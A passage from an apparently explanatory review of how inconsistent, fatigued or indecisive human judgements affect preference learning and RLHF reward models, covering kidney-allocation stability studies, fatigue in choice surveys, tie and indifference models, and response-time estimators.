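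With error-free labels, the best score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The trend held in both sizes of model they tested, though the fit was a little looser. For the smaller model, the curve explained 95% of the variation instead of 99%, and a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

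This is encouraging about the value of more data, but it does not mean that a third of labels can be wrong without harm. Every score on a curve can fall without changing the curve's shape, and the quality of the fit does not measure that loss. The errors were also milder than their overall rate suggests, because Bradley–Terry errors reverse a pair with a utility gap of 4 less than 2% of the time. Random reversals at the same overall rate would reverse a third of those pairs.

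### Errors that the tests leave out

| Study | Simulated errors | Share of labels reversed | Error rate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Random reversals | 10% | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues | Bradley–Terry errors | Varies with the clips | Utility gap |
| Cheng and colleagues | Random reversals | 10% to 50% | Nothing |
| Liang and colleagues | Random reversals | 20% or 40% | Nothing |
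| Pan and colleagues | Reversals at fixed rates | 5% to 20% | At most the correct label |
| Aouad and colleagues | Bradley–Terry errors | 33.6% | Utility gap |

Tests often use random reversals because they are easy to inject, and below a rate of one half they leave the correct answer in the majority. Systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer replies, are harder to tolerate. Once the reward model had learned the bias, RIME would keep the biased answers and might discard correct ones that contradict them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method when errors follow a consistent pattern.

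The myopic teacher comes closest to testing this problem. With it, RIME scored 952 on two-legged walking, almost the same as the 959 it scored with perfect answers. But in that task a clip that ends well is probably good overall, so the bias may rarely have reversed an answer. None of these studies gives simulated annotators different error rates either, although real annotators differ in skill.

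None of these tests makes the error rate rise with the number of queries. Pan and colleagues mention fatigue as a cause of inconsistent labels but do not simulate it. The stochastic teacher's error rate can change as the robot learns and its clips become more or less alike, but the teacher's reliability on any given pair stays the same. The students who taught the backflip spent only about five minutes labelling, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes an earlier method whose noise setting changes during learning to allow for preference drift rather than fatigue.

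B-Pref could simulate fatigue with a small change, replacing the fixed 10% error rate with one that grows after each answer. Lee and colleagues compared schedules that put more of the questions early or late and found no large gain from either, but they tested this only with the perfect teacher. With a teacher who tires, asking early would bring more reliable answers, but those answers would be about the clumsy behaviour of a robot that has barely begun to learn.

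RIME's filter becomes stricter over time, which might suit a person who is getting tired. But if the person's preferences change, the filter could ignore answers that express the new preference and even reverse some of them.

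## Studies of people answering repeated and long series of questions

Researchers choose the error rate of every simulated decision maker. To learn how real people behave, they can ask someone the same question again, or ask a long series of questions and check whether the later answers are less reliable.

### The same kidney choice, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, the descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and weight. Six pairs came up twice in every session, so anyone who completed all ten sessions answered each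 of these pairs 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

They designed three of these pairs to be easy. In one, a patient who would gain 20 years and had two dependents faced a patient who would gain five years and had none. They designed the other three to divide opinion, for instance by setting a patient who would gain 25 years against one who would gain 20 but had waited longer. For each pair, they measured the stability of each person's answers, meaning the share that favoured the patient the person chose more often.

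| | Easy pairs | Divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers favouring the more popular patient | Over 99% | 53% to 72% |
| Average stability | 99.0% to 99.6% | 85.8% to 87.9% |
| Median answer time | 5 to 6 seconds | 6 to 7 seconds |

People therefore departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on divisive ones. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people, the rate for the most divisive pair was 10%. Two answers from the same person to a divisive pair would differ more often, about one time in five, because either answer could be the departure. In the larger experiment, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

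These results do not fit a constant error rate. Several of the simulations described earlier reversed 10% of answers on every pair, which would have lowered stability on the easy pairs to 90%. The 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed would have lowered it to 95%. The observed 99% is consistent with a lapse rate of at most 2%. Boerstler and colleagues did drop any session in which someone failed an attention check, but each session had only two checks, and a person who lapsed 10% of the time would pass both in about nine sessions out of ten.

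Haste doesn't explain the changed answers either. On the divisive pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. Excluding answers that took less than three seconds barely changed the average stability. The number of differences between the patients also seemed to matter little, since one easy pair differed in all five features, as the divisive pairs did, but had a stability of 99%.

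Answers were less stable when the person choosing valued the two patients more equally. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that, on the divisive pairs, stability rose with the fitted utility gap (correlation 0.43). Part of that correlation is automatic, because the repeated pairs supplied a fifth of the answers used to fit each model, and wavering on a pair pulls its fitted gap towards zero. But the contrast between easy and divisive pairs, which doesn't depend on a model, supports the same conclusion.

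This is a problem for a learner because the close pairs are also the most informative. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate where 80% to 90% stability is enough, but not for policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation. They add that a person whose answers change may be indifferent between the options, which is a consistent position. High stability does not rule out the possibility that a person misread the question the same way each time.

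The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models fitted to answers from a fixed, error-free rule agreed on 89%. The researchers take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But random errors on close pairs would also reduce agreement, even if a person's weights never changed. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs. The small gap between 73% and 80% is misleading, because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions and were therefore more precise than the single-session models.

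The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue because the people who found the task most tiring may have dropped out. Only 29 of the 82 people who signed up answered all 600 questions, and the analysis covers the 52 who answered at least half.

### Separating noise from changed preferences

Transport, health and environmental economists have studied fatigue with stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical options such as bus journeys with different fares and travel times. The economists compare how well a model fits the answers at different points in the series of questions, rather than repeating any.

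*Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994) multiplied all utilities by a scale factor that could differ between parts of the data. This factor is much like B-Pref's rationality constant. Noisier answers lower it but leave the ratio between the weights unchanged, so €100 remains worth the same number of quality points. A real change in preferences alters that ratio. The table gives the chair buyer's choice probabilities in both cases.

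| Choice | At the start, w = 0.5 | Tired, with the scale factor halved | After a change of mind, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| C over B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B over D | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Fatigue moves every choice probability towards one half. When the buyer comes to care less about cost, some of these probabilities rise and others fall. Choices between B and D alone are not enough to tell fatigue from this change in preference, because the buyer picks B less often in both cases.

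Each person gives only one answer at each point in the series, so economists pool many people's answers. The resulting average can hide the fact that some people improve while others tire. If everyone answers in the same order, hard questions near the end can also look like fatigue. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, avoided this by using surveys that randomised the order. Lapses are harder to deal with because they shrink large apparent utility gaps more than small ones, so growing inattention can look partly like a change in the weights.

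Bradley and Daly first applied the method to rankings. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine cards describing different services. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best card, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. By the last choice, the scale factor had fallen to about a fifth or a quarter of its initial value. The fall disappeared when they substituted simulated answers with constant error, so the method had not created it. Fitting separate weights at each position improved the model further, so noise was only part of the explanation.

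This matters for BC-EMO, which gives every pair in a ranking the same weight. Pairs from the bottom of a ranking probably deserve less.

### Practice and fatigue in choice surveys

Bradley and Daly's evidence on fatigue came from a Dutch survey that asked people to make up to 16 choices, each between two options. The scale factor fell significantly as people answered more questions. Researchers have often cited this result as a reason to keep surveys short, although it rests on one dataset.

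Daly returned to the question in a 2012 paper with Hess and colleagues. They analysed several surveys from different countries with up to 16 choices per person, and compared a model with one scale factor for the whole series to a model with a separate factor for each position. The scale factor showed no clear downward trend in any of the surveys. Allowing it to vary also made little difference to estimates of how much people would pay for an improvement.

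The weights did vary from one position to another, which Hess and colleagues see as a possible sign that people discover their preferences as they answer. They also found that people's tendency to favour an option regardless of its attributes generally weakened during the survey, as it would if people were learning to use the information given. In a series this short, preference drift may be a bigger problem than fatigue.

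Hess and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. Phillips and colleagues found noisier answers in the second half of a 12-choice survey. Savage and Waldman found that answers got worse among online respondents but not postal ones. Adamowicz and colleagues found no effect over eight choices, and Hole found none over nine. In a four-choice survey by Holmes and Boyle, the last answer was more reliable than the first.

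In other studies, answers became more reliable at first and then less reliable as people tired. The improvement lasted for the first nine choices in a study by Caussade and colleagues, and for the first six in a study by Hu. Brazell and Louviere reported a similar rise and fall in a series of 96 choices. Bech and colleagues gave different groups surveys of different lengths, and found that answers were more reliable with nine choices than with five, but slightly less reliable with 17 than with five. Bateman and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern in a 16-choice survey, where the middle answers were the least reliable and the last was the most reliable.

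In another study by Bateman and colleagues, people repeatedly valued unfamiliar goods. At first, their valuations depended on the form of the question and on amounts mentioned earlier, but both effects disappeared with practice. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, found that most people in their survey had stable preferences, though allowing for learning and fatigue affected the estimates of what people would pay.

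Together, these surveys suggest that practice matters at least as much as fatigue over the first ten or so choices. They are much less informative about series as long as those in RLHF, because only Brazell and Louviere's survey went far beyond 17 choices.

### Longer annotation sessions

Research on annotators covers longer periods of work but far fewer people. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five to compare pairs of AI-written responses. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the group that only chose the better response, by 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the group that set sliders for how strongly they supported and opposed each response. Du doesn't explain what "quality" measures, and in groups of five, one or two people who tired quickly could account for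 the differences.

If the figure for simple choices means that accuracy fell by eight percentage points an hour, these annotators' error rate would rise by about a tenth of a point with each answer, since they took about 45 seconds per pair. For someone who starts with a 5% error rate, more answers to close comparisons would stop helping after about 300 pairs, or nearly four hours, if all answers were weighted equally. A buyer who answers 20 questions about chairs would hardly be affected.

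Du also had annotators repeat a tenth of their work after a week. Self-agreement was 0.73 for simple choices. This is similar to the 68% over three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and somewhat below the roughly 80% implied by the divisive kidney pairs. The difference may arise because two AI-written responses are often close in quality.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, published in May 2026, describes a decline in agreement over about ten weeks among three students labelling tweets by sentiment. The students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, although the increase was consistent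 for only two of the three students.

Longer runs of the same label are weak evidence of automatic labelling, because run length also depends on the mix of tweets. If tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels came in random order, runs would average about 1.6 tweets. A batch with more neutral tweets could lengthen them even if the students read every word. But all three students labelled the same tweets, so the mix cannot explain why the trend was weaker for one of them.

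Speed did not predict agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. The best predictor was how far apart in time they labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, so conversation could explain some of that agreement. The students also spread the later batches over more days as deadlines and exams approached, which makes it hard to separate tiredness from scheduling. Three people labelled single tweets rather than comparing pairs, so the study cannot provide a rate of decline for comparisons.

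### People steering an optimiser

In *The Intelligence in the Loop*, Ou (2023) studied interactive optimisation with real people instead of simulated decision makers. The task was to simplify 3D models, which artists do by removing polygons, the small flat faces that make up a surface. In each round, a program showed four simplified versions of a model, and the person rated them from 0 to 5. The program turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and used them to propose four new versions.

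Two professional artists used the program for three months. They guided the search with their ratings in 134 runs, but only 16 produced a result that satisfied them. In a laboratory test with 20 people, 97 of 200 runs ended satisfactorily. Ratings should have risen as the program learned what people wanted, but Ou found a rising trend in only four of the 79 laboratory runs that lasted at least four rounds. No laboratory run lasted more than 11 rounds, so Ou could have missed all but the strongest trends.

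Interviews with the artists revealed several kinds of faulty answer. One artist rated two identical models 4 and 1 in the same round, and admitted to a habit of giving one model a terrible rating in each round. If all four models are equally good, this habit records a preference where there is none. The same artist sometimes switched to a different goal partway through, which is preference drift. The other artist saw only the front of a wheel and gave it the top rating, although the geometry on the back was faulty.

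Ou attributes the failures to human biases and to the program's assumption that preferences are stable. A weak optimiser could also have contributed. Measuring its contribution would have required simulated users who rated the same 3D models without error. Ou suggests a comparison with simulated users as a possible next step.

Results were better in an experiment where 360 people each used one of six interfaces to improve a text summary or the colours of a photo. Among people who rated one candidate at a time, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 rose over a run from about 0.45 to 0.62 for summaries and from 0.33 to 0.56 for photos. Part of this rise occurred because people could stop as soon as they were satisfied, so many runs would have ended on a high rating. People who compared two candidates spent less time on each candidate and needed fewer rounds than those who rated one.

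In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, Ou, Mayer and Butz asked 60 people with different levels of expertise to improve summaries, photos or 3D models. Novices achieved the same quality as experts in fewer rounds and were more satisfied. People may therefore keep asking for improvements because of high standards, even after the program has found a design as good as any it will produce.

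### Constant error and steady decline

Simulations can include fatigue by making annotators less accurate as they work. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), for example, simulates fatigue that worsens annotators' performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. A steady decline may be realistic for a long working day, but the choice surveys give little reason to expect one over 10 or 20 questions.

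A more realistic simulated person would make most of their errors on close pairs, improve over the first few answers and tire only after many more. For a chair buyer who answers 20 questions, the first answers may be the least reliable, and they also determine where an optimiser searches next. A few practice questions, whose answers the program discards, would be an easy precaution. For an annotator who compares hundreds of pairs, the warm-up matters little compared with fatigue.

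An optimiser can also produce a pattern that looks like fatigue, because it presents more closely matched pairs as it narrows the search. The kidney experiment suggests that this change alone could make a fully alert person answer much less consistently, and Campigotto's extended version of BC-EMO might treat the drop in consistency as a change of preferences.

To check this, a program could repeat a few easy pairs and a few close ones at intervals, shuffling their presentation as Boerstler and colleagues did. If the person gave inconsistent answers only on the close pairs, the difficulty of the questions would be enough to explain the inconsistency.

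## Asking for more than a forced choice: ties, easier questions and response times

If a person is inconsistent only on close pairs, the program can avoid those pairs, or it can collect more than a choice between A and B.

### Informative questions and easy ones

Close pairs seem to be more useful for training language models. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained LLaMA-3-8B on comparisons of its own replies. They generated eight replies to each prompt and used the model's current preferences to predict the margin of preference between any two of them. Training on the pair with the smallest margin worked better than training on a random pair, and training on the pair with the largest margin worked worst. In another test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest made the trained model worse.

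Research on robots suggests the opposite. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, simulated people comparing possible paths for a self-driving car or a mobile robot, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. Their program looks for two paths that could each still be the best, given the answers so far, but would each be a poor choice if the other were the best. It performed well compared with an earlier method that picks the question expected to reveal most about the weights.

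| Task | Correct answers, earlier method | Correct answers, regret method | Quality of the learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 84% | 94% | About equal after ten questions |
| Driving, more features | 92% | 96% | Regret method better |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | 99% | 99% | Regret method much better |

The earlier method was also designed to ask easy questions, and its inventors reported 87% correct answers on the first task. On that task it recovered the weights more accurately than the regret method. The regret method found equally good paths because many different weights lead to the same path, so a program that only has to make a recommendation can ignore the differences between those weights.

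The two findings are compatible because a pair can be hard for the program to predict but easy for the person to answer, and such pairs make the most useful questions. Suppose the program has established that two chairs differ in utility by 3, but not which is better. It gives each answer a probability of one half, yet the buyer will choose correctly 95% of the time. The answer therefore provides 0.72 bits of information about which chair is better, out of the one bit needed to be certain. If the chairs differ by 1, the answer provides only 0.16 bits, and if they are equal it provides none.

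Yang and colleagues did not have to consider how hard people find the questions, because their labels came from another AI model, PairRM, which gives a definite answer however close the replies are. Their advice therefore suits annotators who judge close pairs well, or a learner whose predicted margins are still a poor guide to what people find difficult. With one buyer and 20 questions, the regret method is safer, though it also runs out of easy questions eventually. In the simpler driving task, the simulated people's accuracy dipped at questions 4, 8 and 10, which Wilde and colleagues take as a sign that only similar paths remained. By then a wrong answer does little harm, and the program could reasonably stop.

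Easy questions reduce misjudgements, but under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a careless error on a pair with one clearly better option can outweigh many correct answers. Wilde and colleagues avoided this by having the program treat every answer as 85% reliable, regardless of the pair, which limits the influence of any single answer.

### Ties and the indifference threshold

Even well-chosen questions will sometimes involve two candidates that the person values equally. To learn from a tie, a program needs a formula for how likely one is. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967 by adding an indifference threshold θ to the Bradley–Terry model. The person names a favourite only if its perceived advantage exceeds θ:

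P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − θ)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−g − θ)))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Here the gap g is A's utility minus B's. The probability of a tie is highest when g is zero and falls as the gap widens in either direction, so a recorded tie pulls the fitted gap towards zero. When θ is zero, ties have zero probability and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The table uses θ = 1. The last two columns show the gap that a plain Bradley–Terry fit would give with very many answers if the program discarded ties, or if the buyer had to choose and flipped a coin for each tie.

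| True gap | Better chair chosen | Tie | Worse chair chosen | Inferred gap, ties dropped | Inferred gap, ties settled by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B and C) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (B and A) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 (A and D) | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 (B and D) | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.89 | 2.61 |

Dropping ties exaggerates every gap between the chairs, because the remaining answers come from when the buyer felt sure. Settling ties by coin flip shrinks every gap. Neither changes the order of the chairs, which may help explain why ties and skipped questions did no harm in the B-Pref tests. The order can change when people settle ties in a consistent direction, as they seemed to do in the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues.

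A tie option is also useful when the person doesn't use it. If the buyer could have called a tie but chose B, a wide gap is more likely than if the choice had been forced. When the true gap is 3, the formulas imply that one answer with a tie option gives as much information about the size of the gap as 2.3 forced choices. The figure falls to 1.4 for a gap of 1 and to 1.15 for equal chairs.

### Indifference and inner conflict

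The threshold model treats all close pairs alike. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes people who are indifferent between two options from people whose own priorities strongly favor opposite options. People are indifferent when asked whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted when they must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

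Their model keeps two scores for each comparison, the total weighted evidence for the first candidate and the total for the second. The sum of the scores, r, measures how much is at stake, and their difference, κ, is the utility gap. The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold, and in conflict if r is above it but κ is less than a set fraction of r. In the examples below, the buyer is indifferent when r is under 0.5 and in conflict when r is at least 0.5 but κ is under a quarter of r.

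| Pair | Evidence from quality | Evidence from cost | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chairs that differ by 0.1 quality points and €20 | 0.1 for one | 0.1 for the other | 0.2 | 0 | Indifferent |
| B and C | 1 for C | 1 for B | 2 | 0 | In conflict |
| A and B | 2 for B | 1 for A | 3 | 1 | Prefers B |
| A and C | 3 for C | 2 for A | 5 | 1 | In conflict |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers for the first two pairs, and also for the last two. In this model the answers differ, because the threshold for naming a favourite rises with the amount at stake. The response model then adds noise by using the tie formulas above for the probability of choosing each candidate, with κ as the gap and the set fraction of r as the threshold. The remaining probability is that of reporting conflict. Flanigan and Si prove that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry and similar models if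 both thresholds are zero and each case can be judged on its own.

They also looked for indecision in interviews from an earlier kidney allocation study, in which 20 people each talked through three comparisons. Eighteen people showed at least one sign of it, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on at least two of the three comparisons. These signs show that people hesitate, but they don't show whether people would have used an "undecided" button.

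### Priorities that no single comparison reveals

Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, so a person cannot express them one case at a time. Suppose a program must give each of two identical goods to Ann or Ben, and the person being asked mainly wants Ann and Ben to get one each. That priority doesn't determine who should get the first good, because the answer depends on who gets the second. If the person also cares slightly about family, and Ann is a relative, they will name Ann both times. A program that fits these answers perfectly would give weight only to family and allocate both goods to Ann.

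Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is exactly balanced in this way, no method can recover its weight from such comparisons, however many there are. A nearly balanced priority does affect the answers, but the usual model misinterprets it. Someone who wants Ann to have 55% of the goods and Ben 45% would lean slightly towards Ann in each case, and the program would again give Ann everything. These errors arise even when people answer without mistakes, lapses or fatigue, so regularisation does not prevent them. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret the comparisons.

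### What indecision costs, and what it can teach

Flanigan and Si measured the effect of forced choices by simulating 40 people who each weighed five features of a candidate. A Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, chose informative questions and assumed that answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model when they had a clear preference. When they were indifferent or conflicted, they used one of the rules in the table. The losses are shares of the available utility.

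| Rule for settling indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but most recommendations were still good. As with other systematic errors, the rule unrelated to what the person valued was the most harmful. These results are reassuring for choosing a chair, but less so for a policy that must treat every patient well, because there the worst case matters.

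A second experiment compared five learners that each asked 100 questions. The person always answered exactly as the relevant model predicts, so the forced choices here were unbiased. The figures are for moderately high thresholds of 0.4, and the largest possible weight error is 2.

| Learner | Average loss after 25 questions | Weight error after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forces a choice | 1.2% | 0.16 |
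| Discards indecisive answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| Uses a single "undecided" answer | Almost the same as the next row | Almost the same as the next row |
| Uses separate answers for indifference and conflict | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Uses separate answers and also has to learn the thresholds | Almost the same as the row above | Almost the same as the row above |

Discarding indecisive answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs their contractors could not compare, was the worst policy. Using those answers was far better than forcing a choice, except at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything. Distinguishing indifference from conflict hardly affected learning speed, so one "undecided" button would be enough. The distinction could still matter to whoever uses the results, because a conflicted person, unlike an indifferent one, may regret either outcome.

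Part of the gain probably comes from how the simulated people reported indifference. The response model adds noise to the boundary between choosing and conflict, but not to the boundary of indifference, so every answer shows without error whether the total evidence is above or below the threshold. Real people would not be so exact, and a learner that assumed they were could rule out the true weights after one careless answer, as programs with hard constraints do. Flanigan and Si add that people might press "undecided" to save effort, and that the gain may be smaller when the program does not choose the questions.

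### Preference strength from response times

Response times can also show how strong a preference is, with no extra effort from the person. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to describe quick decisions. As a person thinks, evidence builds up at an average rate μ, called the drift, with random fluctuations around it. A stronger preference means a larger drift. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, or B when it reaches −a.

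A short derivation connects the drift to what a program can record. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The evidence at the moment of choice is then a times the choice. The fluctuations average out to zero, so the average final evidence must equal the drift times the average time taken:

a × average choice = μ × average time

μ / a = average choice / average time

The model also gives a formula for the choices alone, P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ)), which is Bradley–Terry with a utility gap of 2aμ. The table sets a to 1 and measures time in units of the average response time for two equally valued options. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows how many untimed answers contain as much information about the gap as one timed answer.

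| Utility gap | Better candidate chosen | Average time | Untimed answers per timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

When people strongly prefer one candidate, their choices hardly vary, but their response times keep getting shorter as the gap widens. Response times add no information when the candidates are equal. Response times and tie options therefore both help most on pairs that people find easy.

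In practice a program usually sees each pair once, so it has to predict the average time from the candidates' features. If the prediction is 10% too low, simple division makes the preference look 11% too strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that reduces this problem:

(Y − (T − t)s − rt)²

Y is the choice, T the recorded time, t the predicted average time, s a rough first estimate of the preference strength, and r the estimate to be fitted. The error in r depends on the product of the errors in t and s. If both are 10% off, r is off by about 1%.

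Sawarni and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate approaches the truth as fast as if the program had known every average time from the start. For linear utility functions, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, while the error of theirs grows only polynomially. Their loss also gave the most accurate results in tests on linear utilities, small neural networks and a large set of AI-generated images. However, the response times in those tests were all simulated with a drift-diffusion process, so the tests show how well the method works when people behave as its model assumes.

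Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, use the same ratio with a simpler loss. Each answer contributes tr²/2 − Yr, where t is now the recorded time. For linear utilities, they prove that the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of answers, n, grows. The ratio remains correct even if the person starts each decision leaning randomly towards one side, as long as the leanings average zero, and the method works without information about their size.

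They also tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which real people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. After learning from 100 of a participant's choices, the model predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. It also estimated that participants were more patient than the choice-only model did.

### Fast clicks and hasty answers

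These methods treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, but it may be a careless click. Take the earlier example in which one mistake outweighed six correct answers, and suppose each careful answer took 0.9 time units. If the mistake took as long, the loss used by Echenique and colleagues gives a weight of −0.08, as the plain Bradley–Terry model did. If the mistake was a careless click after 0.05 units, the weight becomes −0.77. The sign is wrong in both cases, but the fast click makes the wrong preference look about nine times as strong.

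With many answers, careless clicks do little harm if they are fast and random. They favour each side equally and add almost no time, so they barely change the ratio of average choice to average time. Suppose a person lapses on 10% of answers about a pair with a utility gap of 3. If each lapse takes 0.1 units, the ratio gives a gap of 2.95, while the choices alone give 2.28. If the person instead looks at their phone and clicks at random after 3 units, the ratio gives only 1.93. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in one version of their method, which would limit the harm from slow lapses but not from one fast click in a short session.

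A program can catch some of the fast clicks by estimating how long it takes just to see or read the candidates. Anyone who answers sooner than that can't have compared them. Sawarni and colleagues subtract this delay from each response time and show that a small error in the estimate matters little. The delay is harder to estimate for chatbot replies, because longer texts take longer to read. If the program ignores this, it will underestimate how strongly people prefer one long reply to another.

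Haste can also affect a whole session. A tired buyer may settle for less evidence before choosing, which the model represents as a lower boundary a. If the boundary halves while the preferences stay the same, choices become less consistent, and an estimate based on choices alone makes every preference look half as strong. An estimate based on the ratio μ/a, which also uses response times, makes every preference look twice as strong. Echenique and colleagues show that a program can combine the two estimates to recover both the drift μ and the boundary a. If the preferences had weakened instead, both estimates would have fallen. Response times could therefore distinguish a hurried person from one who no longer cares much, which choices alone cannot do.

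### Engagement and gaze

Wang and Zaman judge attention from a person's whole pattern of answers rather than single clicks. They asked 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised online workers to choose between pairs of films, musicians, mathematicians and other subjects. The workers took 2.1 seconds on average and the students 3.2. The workers chose the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time, and the students 21%. The students had a stronger tendency to slow down on closely matched pairs, with a correlation of 0.74 against the workers' 0.35 in one set of figures and 0.84 against 0.55 in another.

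Their model gives each person an engagement level, which affects both their choices and their decision times. It splits each response time into a delay for recognising the items and a decision time, and only the decision time depends on the items' utilities. Choices by people with low estimated engagement affect the estimated utilities less. The model fitted the data better than traditional choice models did. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence about attention, because online workers may have more varied tastes than students at one university. That would also bring the shares closer to half. The study had already excluded anyone who failed to pick the larger of two numbers, so the least attentive people were probably missing.

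In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as each made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts. Their model learns from each choice, how long it took, and how long the student looked at each of six attributes. They report that adding the response and viewing times brought the model closer to the students' actual preferences. Students looked longest at the monthly fee (4.4 seconds on average) and least at the initial deposit (1.4 seconds).

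Long looks are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues assume in their model that people look longer at an attribute when two contracts are close on it, but they interpret the long looks at the monthly fee as a sign of its importance. The model also has no separate term for careless answers, though the gaze data could help identify them. The average response took 28.6 seconds, but the average looking times for the six attributes add up to only about 15.5 seconds, so total time is a poor measure of how long someone spent comparing the contracts. If a student never looked at the monthly fee, their choice is weak evidence of how much that fee matters to them.

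## What audits of feedback data imply for learning human values

Response times, "undecided" buttons and repeated questions help identify faulty answers, but most feedback data lacks them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include the same person judging the same reply twice, so they audited two datasets that allow some checking. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. Random errors in such data would average out as the data grew, but a reward model would learn any systematic errors.

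### Four kinds of response

| Response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view on the matter | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task or did not pay attention | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
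| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a genuine preference should stay the same despite small changes in how a researcher measures it. They propose asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and checking whether answers about the same value are consistent. None of these tests can detect annotators who understand a question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may answer consistently.

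The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a larger set of pairs, which appears to be the basis for the claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent more than half the time. But that rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. If it measured changes of mind about the same material, it should fall as the prompts become more alike. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores, so 20% is the safer figure.

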